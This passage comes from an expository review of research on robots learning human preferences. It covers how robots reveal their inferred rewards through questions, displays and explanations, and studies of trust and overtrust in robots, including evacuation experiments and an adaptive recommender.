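In the paper's example, z has a mean of 0 and a spread of 0 for distance from the stack, and a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3 for height. The table compares two possible questions, with assumed information gains of 0.5 and 0.3 bits. For simplicity, it uses the match between the question and z in place of the full probability.

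| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| First motion | Height 0.2, reaches the stack | Height 0.2, reaches the stack |
| Second motion | Height 0.8, ends a distance of 1 away | Starts high, comes down to the stack, average height 0.6 |
| Stack distance, mean and spread | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Height, mean and spread | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.4 and 0.2 |
| Match with z | exp(−0.5) = 0.61 | exp(−0.02) = 0.98 |
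| Total at λ = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Total at λ = 1 | 1.11 | 1.28 |

At λ = 0.5 the robot narrowly prefers A, which has the larger difference in height. At λ = 1 it prefers B, which makes clear that the robot is unsure only about height. As the robot learns, it has less information left to gain, so its questions gradually shift toward showing what it has learned. Habibian and colleagues prove this for a person whose preferences are fixed and whose answers are consistent with them.

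The researchers first tested whether people can tell from a robot's questions what it is unsure about. Fifty people online watched sets of three questions chosen only to reveal what the robot had learned, and they correctly judged which of three preferences it was unsure about. In simulations, people learned no more about the robot from questions chosen only to gather information than from random ones. The robot, in turn, learned no more from questions chosen only to reveal what it had learned than from random ones. Questions chosen for both purposes did about as well on each measure as the better of the two single-purpose methods.

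Ten people then taught a real robot arm three tasks, answering eight questions per task. They found the mixed questions easier to answer, more revealing and more focused than purely informative ones (p < 0.01 for each). They noticed no significant difference in what the robot finally learned.

A second group of ten participants gave more useful evidence. In one task, Habibian and colleagues secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People who got the mixed questions noticed that it had learned the other two preferences but not this one. With purely informative questions, they were unsure about all three. In the other task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. The robot had usually learned what they wanted after two to four questions. Participants stopped after about six mixed questions, but with the informative ones they never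 felt confident enough to stop and answered all twelve. Seeing what the robot has learned therefore also reduces the effort of teaching, which supports the fourth premise.

These studies were small, and the robots had only a few preferences to learn. One participant changed their mind so often that it was unclear when the robot was ready, which is a small sign of what happens when the first premise fails. Others didn't know how to answer when one option got the height right and the other got the stacking right.

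The fifth premise also requires that the owner be able to correct a mistake after seeing it. If the arm is wrongly confident that the laptop doesn't matter, a revealing question will show two routes that both pass over the keyboard. The owner can see the error, but neither answer corrects it, so they need another way to respond, such as pushing the arm or telling it what is wrong.

### Keeping several teachers up to date

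In a household, several people may teach the same robot without seeing each other's lessons. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, study what happens when a teacher's beliefs about what the robot knows become outdated. In their setup, the teacher chooses which two options to compare. A teacher who already knows the right answer can choose a pair that rules out three-quarters of the robot's remaining possibilities, which gives the robot two bits of information. A robot that chooses its own questions can expect at most one bit. But a teacher may waste a lesson on, for example, the mug's position if they don't know that someone else has already taught it.

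The robot opens a teaching session by showing the teacher two arrangements and marking the one it believes is better. To choose the pair, it estimates what the teacher thinks the robot knows, then picks arrangements that fit its actual belief and rule out as much as possible of the teacher's mistaken picture of that belief. Mirenzi and Admoni compare this method with showing a pair that summarises the robot's average belief.

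In simulation, teachers who always knew the robot's belief needed about 0.8 rounds per feature to reach a set standard, compared with 1.6 when the robot chose the questions. Four teachers taking turns without updates needed 1.1, and corrections from the robot reduced this to 0.95. In the human study, 101 people taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, alternating with a simulated teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot's final estimate was better with corrections than with summaries or no updates. But the effects were small, and in the participants' own rounds corrections did not help significantly more than summaries. The benefit was smaller than expected from the simulations, perhaps because people don't update their beliefs about the robot as neatly as the method assumes.

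### Reading too much into a movement

People also read meaning into a robot's purely functional movements, as some participants did in *ELEGNT* (2025) when they saw attention and intention in them. Even a deliberate human signal can mean something different to observers when a robot uses it. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025), people who wanted an opponent to capture their game piece often paused before lifting it. When a robot arm paused in the same way, observers rated it as more intelligent.

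The most serious mistake people can make about a learning robot is to think it is learning when it isn't. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In a few, the robot learned nothing during the lesson, but its scripted responses and gaze convinced people that it was adapting. They wasted effort exaggerating their actions and changing their timing to suit it.

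Dallas and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake. A robot may update its estimate all the time, but the teacher will notice only when its behaviour visibly changes. This is plausible, since a small change in the weight on clearance often leaves the best route unchanged. However, they offer it as a hypothetical example, not a finding from the 20 studies. False impressions can also help. In one of the studies, a robot that merely changed position between demonstrations got more varied examples from people and learned better from them.

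Watching a robot also takes time and attention. In Habibian and colleagues' simulations, a person who remembered only the latest question never got a better idea of what the robot knew, but a person who remembered three did. In the hallway experiments, when pedestrians had a second task, their ratings of the different signalling methods no longer differed significantly. Someone cooking dinner beside a robot arm also has another task, so they are more like those pedestrians than like a participant watching videos.

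Even an attentive person may not see the point of a well-chosen question. Merker and colleagues had people answer ten questions about the mug for each of two tasks. Some questions targeted a feature that earlier teaching had covered badly, and some came with a sentence naming that feature. Targeting the feature and naming it each significantly improved the reward the robot learned, and targeting helped more when the feature was also named. Only naming the feature reduced people's workload.

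The sentence also had a drawback. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance them all. In simulations, when people attended only to the named feature, the robot learned quickly at first but could then stall or get worse, because their answers no longer showed how much that feature mattered compared with the others.

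## Robots that state what they have learned through displays and explanations

An owner who only watches the arm has to infer its weights from its routes, and may get them wrong. The robot could instead show its estimate on a screen or describe it in words. It might mark where it is heading, list the features it weighs, or tell the owner which one it is unsure about. All of this takes attention from someone whose hands and eyes may be busy. The fifth premise, that people can see what the robot has inferred and correct it, therefore depends on both whether and how much the robot reveals.

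### Screens, headsets, wristbands and speech

Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish implicit communication, in which people learn about a robot from its behaviour, from explicit communication, in which the robot produces a signal meant to inform them. People must be able to understand an explicit signal, and they can't understand a neural network by looking at its thousands of parameters. Some robots therefore store what they learn in a readable form from the start, such as a decision tree or a list of waypoints (positions the arm will pass through). Others learn in the usual way and extract a summary afterwards. One kind of summary shows the few situations in which departing from the learned behaviour would reduce the reward most, so that a person can check those and skip the rest.

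The robot also needs a channel.

| Channel | Example | Suits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | A simulated arm with its planned waypoints | Detailed information that keeps changing | Flattens depth and draws people's eyes away from the robot |
| Augmented-reality headset | Waypoints drawn in the real workspace | Anything that has a location | Can be heavy to wear |
| Lights and projections | Coloured lights on the arm, an arrow on the floor | Status and direction | Little detail |
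| Touch | A wristband that squeezes when the robot is unsure | Alerts and forces | Only simple messages |
| Speech | "I inspect a part when it is the wrong size" | Reasons | Takes time to hear and can interrupt |

More immersive channels are not always more informative. In an experiment by Diehl and colleagues, cited by Habibian and colleagues, people watched simulated robot motions on a screen and in augmented reality. They preferred augmented reality, but made as many mistakes in spotting faulty motions with it as with the screen. Struckmeier and colleagues found that people identified a robot's errors more accurately when its spoken messages were short and focused than when they were long. Mullen and colleagues combined a headset that showed what the robot had learned with a wristband that vibrated when the robot needed help, and teams did better with both than with either alone. But badly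 combined channels can confuse people and lower their trust.

People can also edit readable forms. French and colleagues' robot turned demonstrations into a behaviour tree, a kind of flowchart, and a teacher who found a faulty step could fix it directly. With a system by Brawer and colleagues, someone who learns that a robot inspects parts by size can tell it not to, and the robot temporarily changes its behaviour. Such edits can fix mistakes that choosing between two routes would not.

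### Teaching a robot to assemble a chair

The review includes a new experiment, in which 12 people taught a robot arm to fit legs into the base of a small chair. The arm began with a rough idea of the task from a few expert examples. Participants watched it work and moved it to the right waypoint whenever they thought it was going wrong. Each of them taught it in three conditions:

- **Motion only.** The robot gave no signal apart from its behaviour.
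- **Screen.** A monitor beside the robot showed a simulated arm and a sphere at each learned waypoint, green if the robot was confident and red if it was unsure.
- **Headset and wristband.** Markers appeared at the waypoints in the real workspace, and an inflatable band squeezed the person's wrist as the arm neared a waypoint it was unsure about.

To estimate its confidence, the robot trained several copies of its policy from different random initializations and compared their outputs. It counted as confident when the copies closely agreed on where to go next.

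With motion alone, people were wrong 35 per cent of the time about which leg the robot was reaching for. One participant "corrected" the robot towards the rightmost leg when it was reaching for the leftmost, which taught it about a step it wasn't attempting. This never happened with either display. The robot also learned to place the legs more accurately with the screen than with motion alone, and most accurately with the headset and wristband. Participants found both displays easier to interpret than motion, but they liked the screen best and trusted only the screen significantly more than motion alone. Several complained that the headset was heavy.

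People always used the headset and the wristband together, so the experiment can't show which of them made the difference. A green sphere can also mark a wrong waypoint, because copies trained on the same corrections share the same errors. If a stiff joint skewed all of someone's corrections in one direction, the copies would agree on the wrong waypoint and the display would show green. Since the robot copied actions instead of inferring a reward, the spheres could show people where it would go but not what it was trying to achieve.

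### Steering with a robot that shows its guess

In shared autonomy the person steers while the robot guesses their goal, so a wrong guess affects the arm immediately. Many systems blend the two commands:

u = (1 − α)·u_h + α·u_r

Here u_h is the motion the person commands, u_r is the motion the robot would choose for the goal it estimates is most likely, and u is the arm's actual motion. α (alpha) runs from 0 (full manual control) to 1 (full autonomy) and rises with the robot's confidence in that estimate.

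Suppose a person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm right, towards a can, at 10 centimetres a second. The robot has inferred that they want a bottle on the left and would move left at the same speed. If the robot's command has a weight of α = 0.3 and the person's has the remaining 0.7, the arm moves right at 4 centimetres a second. At α = 0.5 it stands still, and at 0.6 it moves left at 2 centimetres a second. A person who can't see what the robot has inferred might well think the joystick is faulty.

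*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing the robot's guess helps. Twenty-five people used a game controller to steer a robot arm in two tasks. In one, they put bottles and condiments on two shelves. In the other, they picked three objects out of a cluttered group of six and put them in the right recycling bins, in a set order. Everyone tried six conditions in each task and then chose a favourite.

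| Condition | What the person got | Favourite for shelving | Favourite for sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | No help from the robot | 4% | 8% |
| No feedback | Blended control only | 8% | 4% |
| Sparse visual | Blended control, and a box on a tablet around the likeliest object | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | Blended control, and boxes around all candidates with names and confidence scores | 52% | 16% |
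| Sparse spoken | Blended control, and the name of the likeliest object whenever it changed | 12% | 16% |
| Rich spoken | Blended control, and the name and confidence score of each candidate above 40% | 0% | 8% |

All four kinds of feedback made the robot's guess match the person's assigned object more of the time and change less often. Both results held in both tasks, with no significant differences between the kinds of feedback. The robot guessed and blended in the same way throughout, so people must have steered more clearly once they knew its guess, much as the people commanding Yuan and colleagues' scouts gave better feedback once they had heard reasons.

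Belsare and colleagues treat each change in the robot's guess as a sign that the person was correcting it. This is an indirect measure of effort, because a robot stuck on the wrong object would also rarely change its guess. Correct guesses increased, so the robot probably wasn't stuck, but a drop in changes doesn't prove that people put in less effort.

Revealing the full set of probabilities was not consistently better than revealing only the top guess. Feedback had little effect on trust, which participants rated on a seven-point scale after each condition. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the sparse visual display in the sorting task scored significantly higher than the version without feedback (5.52 against 4.56). The same display's advantage in the shelving task (5.28 against 4.40) was not significant. In a final questionnaire, people rated visual feedback above spoken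 feedback for both trust and understanding. Some found the longer spoken messages very distracting, especially when the robot's guess kept changing, though a few liked short ones because they could keep watching the arm.

About half the participants preferred the rich display for shelving, but only four of the 25 did for sorting. One participant had liked the confidence scores during shelving but ignored them during sorting. Belsare and colleagues conclude that a display should show less when a scene is crowded. This is plausible, but they compared only two tasks. Their statistical test shows that favourites were unevenly spread across the six conditions, but it does not show that the shift from rich to sparse was more than chance. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a large comparison of ways to explain a computer agent's decisions, lends their conclusion some support, as it also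 reports shortcomings in confidence scores. It found counterfactual explanations, which describe how the decision would change if the circumstances did, more beneficial.

The participants came from a university campus and were 28 years old on average. Many assistive arms are intended for people with motor impairments, and Belsare and colleagues leave testing with this group to later work. The robot also inferred only people's goals, not how they wanted the objects carried.

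### Naming the feature in doubt

To correct a reward, the owner needs to know which feature the robot has misjudged. *Robots That Know What to Ask* deals with demonstrators who are too busy with the cup to attend to the laptop. To show why more demonstrations of this kind can't settle whether the person cares about the laptop, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

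Let feature 1 be clearance from the laptop. Its weight θ₁ is how much the person cares about clearance, and β₁ is how reliably their demonstrations reflect that. A person who is indifferent to the laptop might have a θ₁ of 0 and a β₁ of 2, while a person who cares but isn't paying attention might have a θ₁ of 0.6 and a β₁ of 0. The first term is zero for both people, so they produce the same demonstrations with the same probabilities. When one β covers every feature, the robot can still infer the ratio between the weights from behaviour, but it can't when each feature has its own β.

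The robot can still work out which features to ask about. A feature's value tends to vary less between demonstrations when people attend to it than when they don't. Some features normally vary more than others, so Merker and colleagues simulate demonstrators who pursue every possible combination of features. They record how much each feature varies when the demonstrators pursue it and when they ignore it. Suppose the variation in distance from the laptop across a real person's demonstrations is four times as likely if the person ignored that distance as if they attended to it. The probability that they ignored it would then rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

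Before this calculation, a language model removes features that a typical person wouldn't care about, such as the mug's distance from a fork. The robot then tells the person which of the remaining features it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations that focus on that feature. When it combines the new demonstrations with the old ones, it assumes a high β for the named feature in the new set and a low β in the old set. It does the opposite for the other features.

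In simulation, this method generally recovered the reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about random features. The benefit was smallest when the neglected feature was height above the table, because routes that did well on the other three features could happen to be low. However, if the laptop was always at the far edge of the table, the distance to it may hardly have varied, and the variance test would give the robot no reason to ask about it.

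Merker and colleagues then had 12 people, most with some experience of robots, guide a real arm that held a mug. In the unguided condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In the replay condition, it first carried out the motion it currently estimated to be best. In the explanation condition, it named the feature it was uncertain about, either distance from people or distance from the laptop. The robot learned from three new demonstrations for each feature and a fixed set of earlier ones.

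| | Unguided | Replay | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in normalized reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Average workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Normalized reward measures how good the robot's chosen motions really are, on a scale from the worst available motion to the best. The explanation condition scored significantly higher than the other two, but only by about 2 per cent of the scale. The differences in workload and preference were not significant. Naming a feature had made comparison questions less demanding, but here people still had to guide the arm through the whole motion.

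Most of the measured benefit of the explanation came from how the robot weighted the new demonstrations. In the explanation condition alone, the robot treated them as focused on one feature. When Merker and colleagues gave the same demonstrations ordinary weighting, the change in reward was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When they used the single-feature weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The explanation did justify this weighting, since a robot that has just asked about the laptop can reasonably assume that the person was thinking about the laptop. After a replay, by contrast, people often misjudged which feature the robot had got wrong.

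The explanation changed how people moved the arm, though not entirely as intended. They became less consistent about the features the robot hadn't named. Their average distance from the named object barely changed, but it varied more from person to person. Some thought the request about the laptop meant they should demonstrate a safe working distance, and went closer than before. Others kept the arm as far away as they could. A robot that names a feature should therefore probably also show what it proposes to do about it. People who preferred the replay liked having a concrete motion to correct, so combining the replay with the explanation seems worth testing.

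The robot had easier conditions in the study than it would have in a home. Its explanation always named the right feature, whereas a working robot would depend on the variance test. The researchers also told participants all four objectives and reminded them before each condition, so nobody was supposed to be indifferent to the laptop. If an owner doesn't care about the laptop, a request to focus on it is misleading, and the robot will give the resulting demonstrations extra weight. Merker and colleagues suggest first asking whether the feature matters, a step that looks essential in a home.

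### Explaining the weights

A robot could also disclose the reward function itself, which Sanneman and Shah consider particularly useful for value alignment. It can describe the features and weights or show the behaviour they produce. The coffee-carrying arm could display "clearance 0.6, speed 0.4" or show the routes it would take around laptops in several positions.

It is harder to tell whether people have understood. Few people told that the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 could work out which of two similar detours the arm would take. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, tested four measures of how well a person's and a robot's rewards match, and found that they reflected both feature alignment (how similar the two sets of features and weights are) and policy alignment (how similar the resulting behaviour is). Researchers can use the same measures to check what a person has learned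 about the robot or what the robot has learned about the person.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a broad range of ways to explain a reward to people. When a reward had more features, people understood it less well and had a higher workload. Giving people the reward information directly worked well regardless of the number of features, but giving them all or nearly all of it was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions, which group related features, produced the second-best understanding, behind direct information. When there were many features, abstractions were also associated with a lower workload and better ratings.

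Detailed disclosure therefore did better here than in Belsare and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that a list of weights doesn't change while someone reads it, whereas the probabilities on the tablet changed as people steered.

Good groupings usually depend on a designer's judgement. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) generated groupings automatically with a method that keeps as much information as possible about the reward while using as little detail as possible about the features. Suppose the mug passes equally often over a laptop, a phone, a bowl and a fork, and the robot scores them −10, −8, 0 and 0. An explanation can group these objects in several ways.

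| Groups in the explanation | Detail | Average error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop, phone, bowl, fork | 2 bits | 0 |
| Laptop, phone, anything else | 1.5 bits | 0 |
| Electronics, anything else | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Any object | 0 bits | 4.5 |

Separating the bowl from the fork adds detail but no accuracy. Grouping the laptop and the phone together as electronics introduces a small error, and treating all objects alike hides everything the robot has learned.

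Sanneman and colleagues tested such explanations in a grid-navigation task and a task about collecting coloured samples. In both, people given more detailed explanations had a higher workload, and people given less accurate ones understood the reward's features less well. Only in the navigation task did people also understand the robot's behaviour better when the explanations were more accurate. The sample-collection task used more complicated pictures, so even a well-chosen grouping may not help if the display is hard to read. Groups can also hide exceptions. An owner who wants the laptop protected but doesn't care about an old phone would see nothing wrong with the label "electronics".

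Understanding a reward helps alignment only if it leads to a better reward. Mahmud and colleagues build this improvement into learning with REVEALE, a framework with a learning phase and a verification phase. It checks that the robot has learned the reward the demonstrator intended, rather than another that fits the same demonstrations, by using explanations of how much each feature contributes.

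### What to disclose, when and to whom

What a robot should show a person depends on what that person can do with the information. Someone steering the arm can change direction at once, so showing the robot's current goal is usually enough, and Belsare and colleagues' results give little reason to add probabilities. Before giving a demonstration, a teacher needs to know which feature is still uncertain and how the robot would currently handle it. An owner deciding whether to leave the robot alone in the kitchen needs to see the weights, grouped if there are many.

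That owner should also be able to see the full list of features, because it can reveal what the robot doesn't measure. If the list contains height, speed and distance from people but nothing about laptops, the owner might notice the omission. A confidence score calculated only from the listed features would not reveal it. But missing features are harder to notice than wrong ones, and none of the experiments above tested whether people would notice them.

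Some evidence suggests that robots should explain their limits early. *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a robot waiter, using data from 113 people. One version explained in advance what it could do and where it might have trouble, another explained problems as they arose, and a third only apologized. On five-point scales, people who got the advance explanation enjoyed the conversation more than those who got apologies (3.93 against 3.34) and were more willing to use the robot again (4.00 against 3.48). The advance explanation did not significantly change their trust in the robot's performance or how easy they found it to use. Explaining problems as they arose was not significantly better than apologizing on any of these measures.

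Three people in the group that got the advance explanation had no experience of social robots, compared with 11 in the group that got apologies, which may account for part of the difference. Also, Reimann and colleagues' robot waiter described its abilities rather than what it had learned about a customer's wishes. The case for early disclosure is stronger when a robot is carrying hot coffee, because the owner needs to see the planned route before the mug reaches the keyboard.

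People also need to know whether their teaching worked. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have studied this less than how machines learn from feedback. After each correction, a robot arm could show its old and new routes side by side so that its owner could see whether a push had moved the mug away from the laptop or only lowered it.

The person who needs the information may not be the one who taught the robot. Sanneman argues for using each user's role and situation to work out what they need to know. A carer who set the arm's preferences might want to review its weights once a week, while a visitor sitting next to it needs to know only which way the mug is about to move. Only the wearer gets information from a headset, so a warning for the visitor has to come from the arm's motion, a light, a projection or speech.

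## Trust in a robot that adapts

An owner who has checked the arm's weights still has to decide whether to keep watching it. The robot saves them very little work if they watch every delivery, but it may spill coffee on the keyboard if they look away too soon. The sixth premise holds, in part, that people will rely on a robot as much as it deserves if it acts on the objective it has inferred. The evidence for this is limited, even though people have more reason to trust a robot that pursues what they want.

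### Trust, reliance and what the robot deserves

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the robot will help when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the room while the arm carries the mug. Trustworthiness is a property of the robot, and *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) includes the robot's capacities, reliability and safety in it. Trust is calibrated when it matches the robot's reliability. If the arm keeps the mug clear of the laptop in 95 deliveries out of 100, an owner who expects 95 has calibrated trust, and one who expects 60 trusts it too little.

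Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguish two failures of reliance, which are misuse (relying on automation inappropriately) and disuse (rejecting its capabilities). They add that reliance is often a matter of degree. For example, an owner might let a robot arm carry water but not coffee.

People can also rely on a robot they don't trust. Someone who can't lift a cup may use a robotic arm they expect to spill the drink, because otherwise they would have to wait for a carer. Someone else may trust the arm completely and still fetch their own coffee because they like the walk.

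In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) found that participants rated one robot as more loyal than another but were no more likely to follow it. Seventeen students and researchers chose which of two words better fitted a set of images, heard the answers of two robot heads, and could then change their own. In a separate task, the robots described pictures. One linked its opinions to human experience, such as how good it is to have someone look after you, while the other talked about things like the colours. Participants rated the robot that talked about human experience as more loyal (4.29 against 3.82 on a six-point scale). When only one robot disagreed with them, they changed their answer less than 3 per cent of the time, whichever robot it was. When both disagreed, they changed it about 23 per cent of the time. Loyalty is not quite the same as trust,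 and neither robot had learned anyone's values, so the result bears only indirectly on alignment.

### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known evidence that people rely on robots too much comes from a 2016 study by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers, mostly students, to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled it, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). With some volunteers, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before it reached the right one. With several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down. Once the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot then pointed to an exit at the back of the building,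 away from the marked doorway everyone had used to come in.

All 26 people in the main comparison followed the robot, including the half it had guided badly a few minutes earlier. Only three of the 42 volunteers across all the trials, including smaller ones with other kinds of failure, left by the marked exit, according to Robinette in R&D World. Some even followed the robot's directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

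This experiment measured reliance, and it is less clear what it shows about trust. The researchers thought the robot might have become an authority figure under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they raised: the volunteers may have known they weren't in danger, been polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Any of these could lead someone to follow a robot they didn't trust. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, so the setting probably mattered a great deal.

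Later findings are mixed. By 2021, Wagner knew of only one evacuation experiment with a physical robot outside his own group's research, as he wrote in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*. The robot in that experiment influenced about 12 per cent of people to follow it. Nayyar and Wagner report in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) that people in their earlier simulations often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. In *Red or blue door* (2024), 75 people searched a virtual maze with a drone, and so few took its advice that the researchers could not run their planned analysis.

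The strongest recent evidence of overtrust comes from UC Merced's *Study* (2024), in which about two-thirds of participants making simulated life-or-death decisions changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them. The researchers had told them that the robot's abilities were limited and its advice might be wrong. This result is harder to explain away than the evacuation, because participants gave up judgements they had already made for advice that was in fact random. Still, the low compliance in the maze shows that people don't overtrust robots in general, and none of the robots in these studies was learning what people wanted.

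### Counting successes and failures

A robot that gives advice needs to predict whether people will take it. Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, use a model in which trust is a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. Two running totals determine the distribution:

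a = starting a + (number of successes × gain per success)

b = starting b + (number of failures × gain per failure)

average trust = a / (a + b)

All four settings can differ from person to person. Suppose someone starts with a and b both at 2, so that average trust is 0.5. Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 2 to b, because this person minds failures more than they value successes. After three successes and one failure, a is 5 and b is 4, so average trust is 5/9, or about 0.56.

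The robot has succeeded three-quarters of the time, but trust has hardly risen. If it kept succeeding at that rate, trust would eventually settle at 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5), or 0.6. To bring this person's trust to 0.9, the robot would have to succeed about 95 per cent of the time. Under this model, trust eventually matches reliability only in people who weigh successes and failures equally.

Some evidence suggests that failures affect trust more than successes do. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on construction-style tasks. Trust in its deliveries rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success, then fell to 57.0 after a failure. The robot also made a glad expression when it succeeded, which may have caused some of the rise. After one failure, 90 per cent of participants were willing to let the robot try again,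 but only 63 per cent were after two.

The model also gives every failure the same weight. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) compares a robot that pushes a bottle over because its gripper didn't open, one that freezes halfway, and one that throws away a stapler instead of the bottle. Each of these failures would add the same amount to b, as would a late coffee or a ruined laptop. The order of events doesn't affect the total either, although *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) found that people judge a robot's reliability before they have enough evidence, which suggests that early events may have a lasting effect.

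### Whose success counts

In Bhat and Shi's task, a soldier searches a town for gunmen. At each site, a drone reports the chance that a gunman is inside, and a recommender (which they also call a robot) advises whether to send an armoured robot in first. Sending it takes time, but going in without it may cost the soldier health. The reward is

R = −(health weight × health lost) − (time weight × time lost)

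and the two weights add up to 1. A recommendation counts as a success if, given what was actually in the building, it served the person's reward at least as well as the other choice would have. The recommender's own reward plays no part in this.

Suppose the person's health weight is 0.7 and the recommender's is 0.3, and each kind of loss carries a penalty of 10, as in Bhat's simulations. The recommender recommends going straight in, and a gunman is inside.

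| | Going straight in | Sending the armoured robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person's reward | −7 | −3 |
| Recommender's reward | −3 | −7 |

The recommender chose correctly by its own objective but failed by the person's, so trust falls. A robot can therefore lose trust while serving its own objective well, and if the two objectives differ enough, getting better at its own won't restore that trust.

The model then turns trust into behaviour:

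chance of following the advice = t + (1 − t) × q

Here t is trust and q is the chance that the person would have picked the recommended action on their own judgement, which the model treats as noisily rational. When t is 0.56 and q is 0.3, the person follows the advice about 69 per cent of the time. Someone with no trust whose own judgement matches the advice 90 per cent of the time will also appear to follow it 90 per cent of the time, so agreement with a robot is a poor measure of reliance on it.

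The formula also implies that the recommender learns less from people who trust it too much, because it infers their weights from whether they take its advice. Suppose one person privately agrees with a piece of advice (q = 0.9) and another privately disagrees (q = 0.1). If both have a trust of 0.9, they follow the advice 99 and 91 per cent of the time, so the recommender can hardly distinguish between them when they comply. At a trust of 0.2, they follow it 92 and 28 per cent of the time.

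### What adapting did for trust

Bhat and Shi compared three strategies for the recommender:

- **Not learning.** It assumed that the person shared its own fixed weights.
- **Learning without adapting.** It estimated the person's weights and used them to predict trust and choices, but still based its advice on its own weights.
- **Adapting.** It estimated the person's weights and adopted them as its own.

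The participants were students at the University of Michigan, 30 in one experiment and 24 in the other. Each played three missions of 40 sites in a computer game, one mission with each strategy, and rated their trust after every site. In the experiment with 30 students, the recommender started with an informed prior, which the researchers had estimated from earlier participants in the same task. In the experiment with 24, it started with an uninformed prior, in which all weights were equally likely.

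| | Not learning | Learning without adapting | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informed prior** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intended reliance (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Uninformed prior** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
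| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intended reliance (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the uninformed prior, adapting clearly raised trust. Participants also agreed with the advice more often, felt less frustrated and thought they had performed better. But their performance, scored as their remaining health and time, weighted by how much each participant said they valued each, did not improve significantly. Bhat suggests that participants had enough information on the screen to make their own decisions, and so made much the same choices whatever the advice was. If so, the adapting recommender learned to advise what they were going to do anyway, and the rise in agreement from 28 sites to nearly 36 is good evidence that it learned but weak evidence that people relied on it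 more.

With the informed prior, adapting made no significant difference to trust. The prior already favoured saving health, as most participants did, so there was little to learn. Intended reliance was significantly lower for the adapting recommender than for the one that didn't learn (3.70 against 4.34). Bhat and Shi suggest that even small adjustments may have made it seem less predictable, but they didn't measure predictability. Participants followed both recommenders at 36 of the 40 sites, so the lower intended reliance did not show in their behaviour. Intended reliance was the only one of seven measures that differed significantly, so chance is also a reasonable explanation.

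Changing the prior between the two experiments may have affected more than the learning, so comparing them doesn't show that learning helps whenever a good prior is missing. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, an early report on 12 people, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) explain that the uninformed prior also set the fixed weights of the recommenders that didn't adapt. If the experiment with 24 people used the same arrangement, those recommenders gave health and time equal weight, in a task where most people care more about health. Adapting would then have done better than a poor default. A good default did at least as well as adapting. Average trust was 0.73 for the recommender that had the informed prior and never learned, and 0.65 for the one that adapted from an uninformed prior. This comparison is only suggestive because the two groups were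 different people.

### Risk, and advice that looks too cautious

In a 2024 follow-up, Bhat used simulated people to study when misalignment matters. When the chance of a gunman was 0.3, people lost little trust in a recommender with the wrong weights. At 0.7, a cautious person lost a great deal of trust in a risk-taking recommender. This is plausible, because when threats are rare, going straight in usually turns out fine, even by a cautious person's standards.

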